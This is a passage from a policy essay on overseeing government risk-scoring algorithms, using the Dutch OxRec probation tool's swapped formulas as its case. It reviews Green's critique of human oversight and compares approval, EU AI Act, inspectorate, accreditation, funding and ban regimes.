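But the score substantially influenced the advice itself. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* cites a study by VU Amsterdam in which OxRec and criminal history had the most influence on officers' final ratings, although the researchers did not consider OxRec decisive. For violent reoffending, OxRec was the strongest factor. Some of the five officers the inspectorate interviewed said that it could be decisive when they were in doubt.

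The probation service can review past cases without reconstructing what each officer was thinking. If the 13 answers are still on file, it can recalculate the scores, as researchers did for Allegheny. It can then select the cases in which the category changes, the officer's rating matched the wrong category, and the person is still in prison or under supervision. A different officer reads each file without seeing either score and writes new advice. If that advice is more lenient, the person and their lawyer receive it and can ask a court or the prison service to act on it.

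Reviewing the affected cases could be manageable. Suppose the simulated shares hold for 10,000 past cases, which would mean 670 people got too high a category. If officers agreed with the score in 78% of those cases, that leaves about 520 people. If one in five of them is still in prison or under supervision, the service has about 100 files to read. It should still tell people outside that group about the error and give them a way to request a review, because an old rating may reappear in a later report.

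Scores that were too low need a different response. Making a final sentence harsher because the state miscalculated a risk would usually be unfair and often legally impossible. But the probation service can reassess people it currently supervises and advise on changes to their conditions where the law allows. A hotline that finds it dismissed referrals because their scores were too low should check on those children before working out who was to blame.

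## Choosing who oversees the deploying organisation

The officers who used OxRec and the organisations that ran it missed the swapped formulas for about seven years, until an outside inspectorate found them. A deployer has some reason not to examine its own tool too closely, because a serious fault would embarrass the people who chose it. So someone else needs to oversee the deployer. The options differ in who must prove what to whom and when, who can stop the tool, and who pays.

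| Regime | What someone must show | When | To whom | Who can stop the tool | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public approval | The agency shows that the tool suits the decision and that staff can oversee it | Before use | A city council, or the public through a comment procedure | The council or agency that refuses approval | The agency |
| EU AI Act | The provider shows that the tool meets the Act's requirements, and a public deployer assesses the effects on people's rights | Before use, with monitoring afterwards | A national market surveillance authority | That authority | Provider and deployer, with taxpayers funding the authority |
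| Sector inspectorate | The deployer answers the inspectors' questions | Usually after launch | The inspectorate, which reports publicly | Often only the deployer or a minister | Taxpayers |
| Hospital committee and accreditation | The hospital shows that it has policies, monitoring and training | Before and after launch | Its own board and the accrediting body | The hospital | The hospital |
| Funding conditions | The agency shows that it has a plan and the capacity to carry it out | Before the money arrives, then in regular reports | The funder | The funder, but only for work it pays for | The funder |
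| Prohibition | Opponents of the tool persuade a legislature to ban it | Before use | The legislature | A regulator or court | Taxpayers |

### Green's case against relying on the operator

Most policies place the main safeguard in the person who sees the score. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", though none of the seven defines the word precisely. The argument against them has six steps:

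1. These policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees the output.
2. The condition protects people only if that person can catch the algorithm's mistakes.
3. People can't do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore makes a flawed tool look safe without making it safe.
5. It also shifts the blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the worker who used it.
6. Governments should therefore stop treating human oversight as the thing that makes a tool acceptable.

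The argument depends mostly on the third step. Green cites experiments in which people followed bad advice and rejected good advice, and others in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. A more basic problem, according to Green, is that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, a harder task than making their own.

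The claim that people can't do this kind of oversight is too strong as a general rule. A screener who predicts less well than the model overall may still have information the model lacks, such as what the caller said this morning. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's screeners caught some of the wrong scores, and the later Colorado trial found signs of better outcomes when teams could see a score they were free to ignore. But OxRec's officers, who had less information, noticed nothing. Legislators can't tell in advance which kind of office they are dealing with, and this is enough to support Green's conclusion that the agency should have to show that its form of oversight works.

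The evidence for the fourth and fifth steps comes mostly from individual cases. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, despite having also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. Green finds a contradiction in the *Loomis* ruling: if a score may only support a sentence the judge would have passed anyway, there is no reason to show it, but if it is meant to improve sentences, it has to change some of them.

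These cases show that leaders can deflect blame onto a human operator. Green doesn't compare places with and without laws that mention human oversight, so the cases don't establish whether such laws lead agencies to adopt more bad tools.

Green adds that even perfect human oversight would not help where people object to the tool's purpose. If people in a city consider facial recognition surveillance unjust, an officer who corrects every false match only makes the surveillance harder to oppose.

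### What an agency would have to prove

Green would replace this reliance on the operator with "institutional oversight", in two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report justifying the tool. The report must show that no ban applies, that the decision is suited to an algorithm, and that the algorithm is trustworthy. To count as trustworthy, the algorithm must have been rigorously tested by evaluators for this task, and outsiders must be able to inspect its code and training data.

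The more a decision depends on individual judgement, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. When a decision depends heavily on such judgement, people should decide without an untrustworthy algorithm, and should use a trustworthy one only if rigorous research shows that it improves their decisions. Sentencing and child welfare decisions probably fall into this category, so most tools in this field would need that evidence before people used them.

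The report must also contain evidence about people using the tool. Green suggests testing it on laypeople online, which is quick and cheap, and then on practitioners in a laboratory. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring after launch, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. In 2022 Green knew of no policy that required tests of people and algorithms together before launch.

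In the second stage, the agency must publish the report and get approval from the public or an elected body before using the tool. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology. The council must discuss each proposal at a public meeting. State and federal agencies could use *notice-and-comment*, the American procedure in which an agency publishes a draft rule, collects comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

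The most persuasive evidence comes from real use, so it is hard to obtain before a council approves a tool. The benefit in Colorado, for example, appeared in the hospital records of real children, which no laboratory exercise could have produced. A council could first approve only a randomised trial with an end date, then vote again when the results arrive. Green asks for monitoring after launch but describes no procedure for withdrawing approval, which the second vote would provide.

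### Cost, delay and political capture

Green says almost nothing about what the experiments and the report would cost. If they cost $200,000, that would be $4 per referral in the first year for a hotline with 50,000 referrals, but $400 for one with 500. Small counties could share the evidence, but findings from one county may not apply in another, since the Public Safety Assessment had different effects in Dane County and Utah.

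Delay can also harm people. If Colorado's estimate of 0.03 fewer injury admissions per child held elsewhere, a county that left 3,000 children without the tool while it waited for approval would see about 90 more admissions. That estimate was not quite statistically significant, and a county can't know beforehand whether its tool would do as well. But delaying OxRec by a year would have kept tens of thousands of faulty assessments out of case files. The harm from delay is therefore a good argument against requiring approval only when a tool already has decent evidence behind it, and such tools should also be the quickest to approve.

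The hardest objection to oversight by a council is political, because a vendor or a popular police chief can lobby the council, while parents under investigation and people in custody are few and can't easily speak at a public meeting. After a child's death makes the news, a council might approve almost any tool presented as a way to prevent the next one. Comment procedures have the same weakness. The American health IT office decided to drop model cards although most of those who commented on them wanted to keep them.

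Elected bodies are more accountable than purchasing departments. A council could reserve seats on its review panel for defence lawyers and for parents who have been through an investigation, and have the city auditor, rather than the agency, choose the technical reviewer. An approval that expires after three years would also limit the damage from a decision made in a panic.

### What the EU requires before and after launch

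The EU assigns oversight of deployers to *market surveillance authorities*, the national regulators that check whether products comply with the law. For police tools, this will generally be a data protection authority. The authority can order a provider to correct or withdraw a tool, but a deployer doesn't need its permission to start using one. For most uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside body.

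Article 27 of the AI Act adds a *fundamental rights impact assessment*. Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, must complete it before they first use most Annex III systems. The deployer describes how and how often it will use the tool, which groups this could affect, what harm they might suffer, and how people will oversee the tool. It also describes what it will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It then notifies the authority of the results.

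The Article 27 assessment resembles the first half of Green's first stage, with two large differences. The deployer has to describe its human oversight but not prove that it works, and nobody has to approve the assessment. Article 27 also doesn't cover tools that are high-risk only under product law, so a hospital could launch an alert for deteriorating ward patients without an assessment.

Public authorities must also add a summary of the assessment to their entry in the EU database, and they may not use a listed system that its provider hasn't registered. Journalists and lawyers can begin their inquiries with these entries, except those for law enforcement tools, which aren't public.

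Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights can request the documents on a high-risk system. Under the July 2026 amendments, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they do this through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body therefore does not have to argue with a vendor, but it depends on a regulator that may have little time.

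The amendments also let the European Commission's AI Office recover the full cost of its enforcement from a company that breaks the rules. This applies only to cases the AI Office handles itself. Those mostly involve systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and few risk scores are built that way.

### Is the EU's delay prudent?

For Annex III tools, these duties now start 16 months later than the original Act provided. The European Union argues in the amending regulation that the changes do not reduce protection. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that the amendments roll back safeguards that do not yet apply. ECNL, a member of that network, warns in *AI Omnibus* that providers will probably rush non-compliant systems to market before the new date.

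Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the delay for the opposite reason. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that legislators delayed the requirements without fixing this. In the regulation's defence, *Digital Omnibus on AI: what changed in the EU AI Act*, from an independent information site on the Act, points out that the regulation rolled back nothing already in force and extended the list of banned practices from eight to ten.

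The 16-month delay matters most for new public tools. Under the original timetable, a probation service that launched one in September 2026 would have had to comply from the first day. Now it has until August 2030, almost four years later, unless it significantly changes the design. Data protection law still applies in the meantime. The delay makes no difference to a tool like OxRec, which a public body launched long before either the original or the postponed date and which already had until August 2030.

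Some delay was probably unavoidable, because a country can't supervise anyone until it has set up a regulator. But legislators could have kept the original date for the impact assessment and the register, which depend much less on technical standards than the provider's duties do.

### Inspectorates that look inside one sector

An inspectorate for prisons, schools or health care knows the work, can interview staff and doesn't need to wait for a complaint. The Dutch inspectors ran every possible combination of answers through the live software's formulas, which none of the other regimes clearly requires an outsider to do.

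The drawback is that inspectors have to choose which tools to examine. If an inspectorate is responsible for 50 tools and can examine five a year, each tool is examined every ten years, and a fault that starts at a random time runs for five years on average before an inspector looks. Inspectors can shorten this delay by examining the tools with the most serious consequences first, or by asking every deployer for test results each year. They may also lack the power to stop the problems they find. OxRec, for example, stayed in use for seven months after the warning.

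### Hospital committees and voluntary accreditation

American hospitals mostly oversee their own tools. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance for hospitals. The Joint Commission's president described the guidance as a way for organisations "to self-govern" (Coalition for Health AI, 2025).

The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* recommends a formal governance structure, which can be part of an existing committee, and regular reports to the hospital's board. Hospitals should ask vendors how they tested a tool and monitor it locally, with more frequent checks for tools that drive clinical decisions than for administrative tools. They should also report safety problems to an independent organisation without revealing which hospital was involved. These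 reports could warn other hospitals that use the same software, but patients wouldn't learn that their own hospital had a problem.

The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate based on the guidance in June 2026. Any health care organisation can apply, as Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports, but the programme does not certify individual tools. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced that it was the first to earn the certificate. The announcement lists the areas reviewed, from governance to staff training, but doesn't name any tools or give error rates. The certificate therefore gives patients evidence that the network has procedures, but not that a particular tool, such as its sepsis alert, works.

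Self-government lets a hospital act quickly, since its own committee can switch off an alert the same afternoon. But hospitals that already take monitoring seriously are the most likely to apply for a voluntary certificate. The Coalition's nearly 3,000 members also include technology companies, which have an interest in light requirements. An accreditor could address both problems by making the checks part of ordinary hospital accreditation and publishing what it found.

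### Conditions attached to public money

A funder can demand evidence without a new law. In 2026 the US government offered $6 million for predictive tools in child welfare, shared among about ten state, territorial or tribal agencies over three years. Each award is between $400,000 and $600,000, and the agencies don't have to contribute their own money. The notice, the Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), set a first deadline of 13 July, with further rounds in 2027 and 2028.

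The conditions have some force, because the federal Children's Bureau must approve an agency's plans before implementation starts. The agency has to explain how it will recalibrate the model, decide whether its cut-offs suit the area, and allow overrides. It must report on its performance twice a year.

The evaluation requirement is weaker. Each agency evaluates its own project and must describe what it will measure and how it will use the results. The notice requires no independent evaluator, no comparison group and no minimum spending on evaluation. The evaluation plan is worth 10 of the 120 points used to score applications, as many as an agency can earn by joining A Home for Every Child, a separate federal initiative.

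The notice also shows how politics can enter through funding. It forbids, as far as the law allows, spending on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including research, yet it gives credit for experience with "ethical and equity considerations". These terms could reasonably leave an agency unsure whether it may use the money to compare error rates by race.

The Administration for Children and Families could have learned much more for the same money by asking all ten agencies to randomise which families' scores staff see. If the effect were similar everywhere, ten trials the size of Colorado's, analysed together, would have about a 94% chance of detecting a 15% change in child removals, compared with about 20% for a single trial.

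### Banning some uses

A ban suits a tool that would be wrong to use even if it worked perfectly. Green calls such limits "red lines" and cites American cities that have banned their police from using facial recognition or predictive policing. Before the EU proposed its AI Act, 62 civil society groups asked for red lines against uses that included risk assessments in criminal justice. The European Commission instead classed most of the uses they listed as high-risk.

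A ban is easy to apply because no agency has to prove anything and no inspector has to test a formula, but it removes good tools along with bad ones. Judges and probation officers would still estimate risk, but without a score that anyone could check. A programming mistake is therefore a poor argument for a ban. Two better arguments, which no accuracy test can settle, are that a person shouldn't lose their freedom because of what similar people did, and that the records behind the score come from unfair policing.

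### One swapped formula under six regimes

Suppose a probation service launches a tool with OxRec's main fault, two formulas swapped from the first day.

| Regime | Would anyone find the swap? | When | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public approval | Only if the evaluators test the software itself, or publish its code | Before launch | An evaluator or an interested outsider |
| EU AI Act | Perhaps, through the provider's own tests or a later investigation | Before launch, or after a complaint | The provider or the authority |
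| Sector inspectorate | Yes, if it chooses this tool | In OxRec's case, after about seven years | Inspectors |
| Accreditation like that for hospitals | Yes, if staff compare outputs with known answers | At the first such check | The deployer's monitoring team |
| Funding conditions | Perhaps, when the agency recalibrates the model | A year or more after launch | The agency's analysts |
| Prohibition | There is no tool to go wrong | | |

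Public approval might easily have failed to expose the errors in OxRec's software, because a council would probably have accepted the tool's Dutch validation study without realising that it did not test the software itself. Experiments with practitioners might not have helped either, because the errors were too small to look odd.

Under the EU Act, the probation organisations would probably have counted as both provider and deployer, because they ran their own version of a published formula. The authority would then have relied on tests by the same people who missed the fault. An impact assessment would have listed wrong scores as a possible harm but would not have shown that the scores were already wrong.

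Recalibration could miss the swap too. The swap made scores too low for detained people and too high for everyone else, so the average across both groups might have looked fine. An analyst would have had to check the groups separately to find it.

The hospital guidance comes closest to the right test when it suggests comparing a tool's outputs with "a set of known parameters". A legislature or funder could make this test compulsory under any regime that allows the tool. Before launch and after every update, someone outside the deployer would run a fixed set of cases through the live software and compare the results with answers calculated independently using the approved formula. If the formula is secret, the provider would have to show it to the tester in confidence. Two or three cases would have exposed OxRec's swap, and a few more on either side of six months' detention would have caught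 its second fault.

Testing whether a tool calculates risk scores correctly takes about a day, and a deployer can do it without waiting for a law. Two probation services could test each other's software every year, provided they agree beforehand to stop using a tool that gives a wrong answer. The test doesn't replace a trial, because it can't show whether the tool helps anyone.
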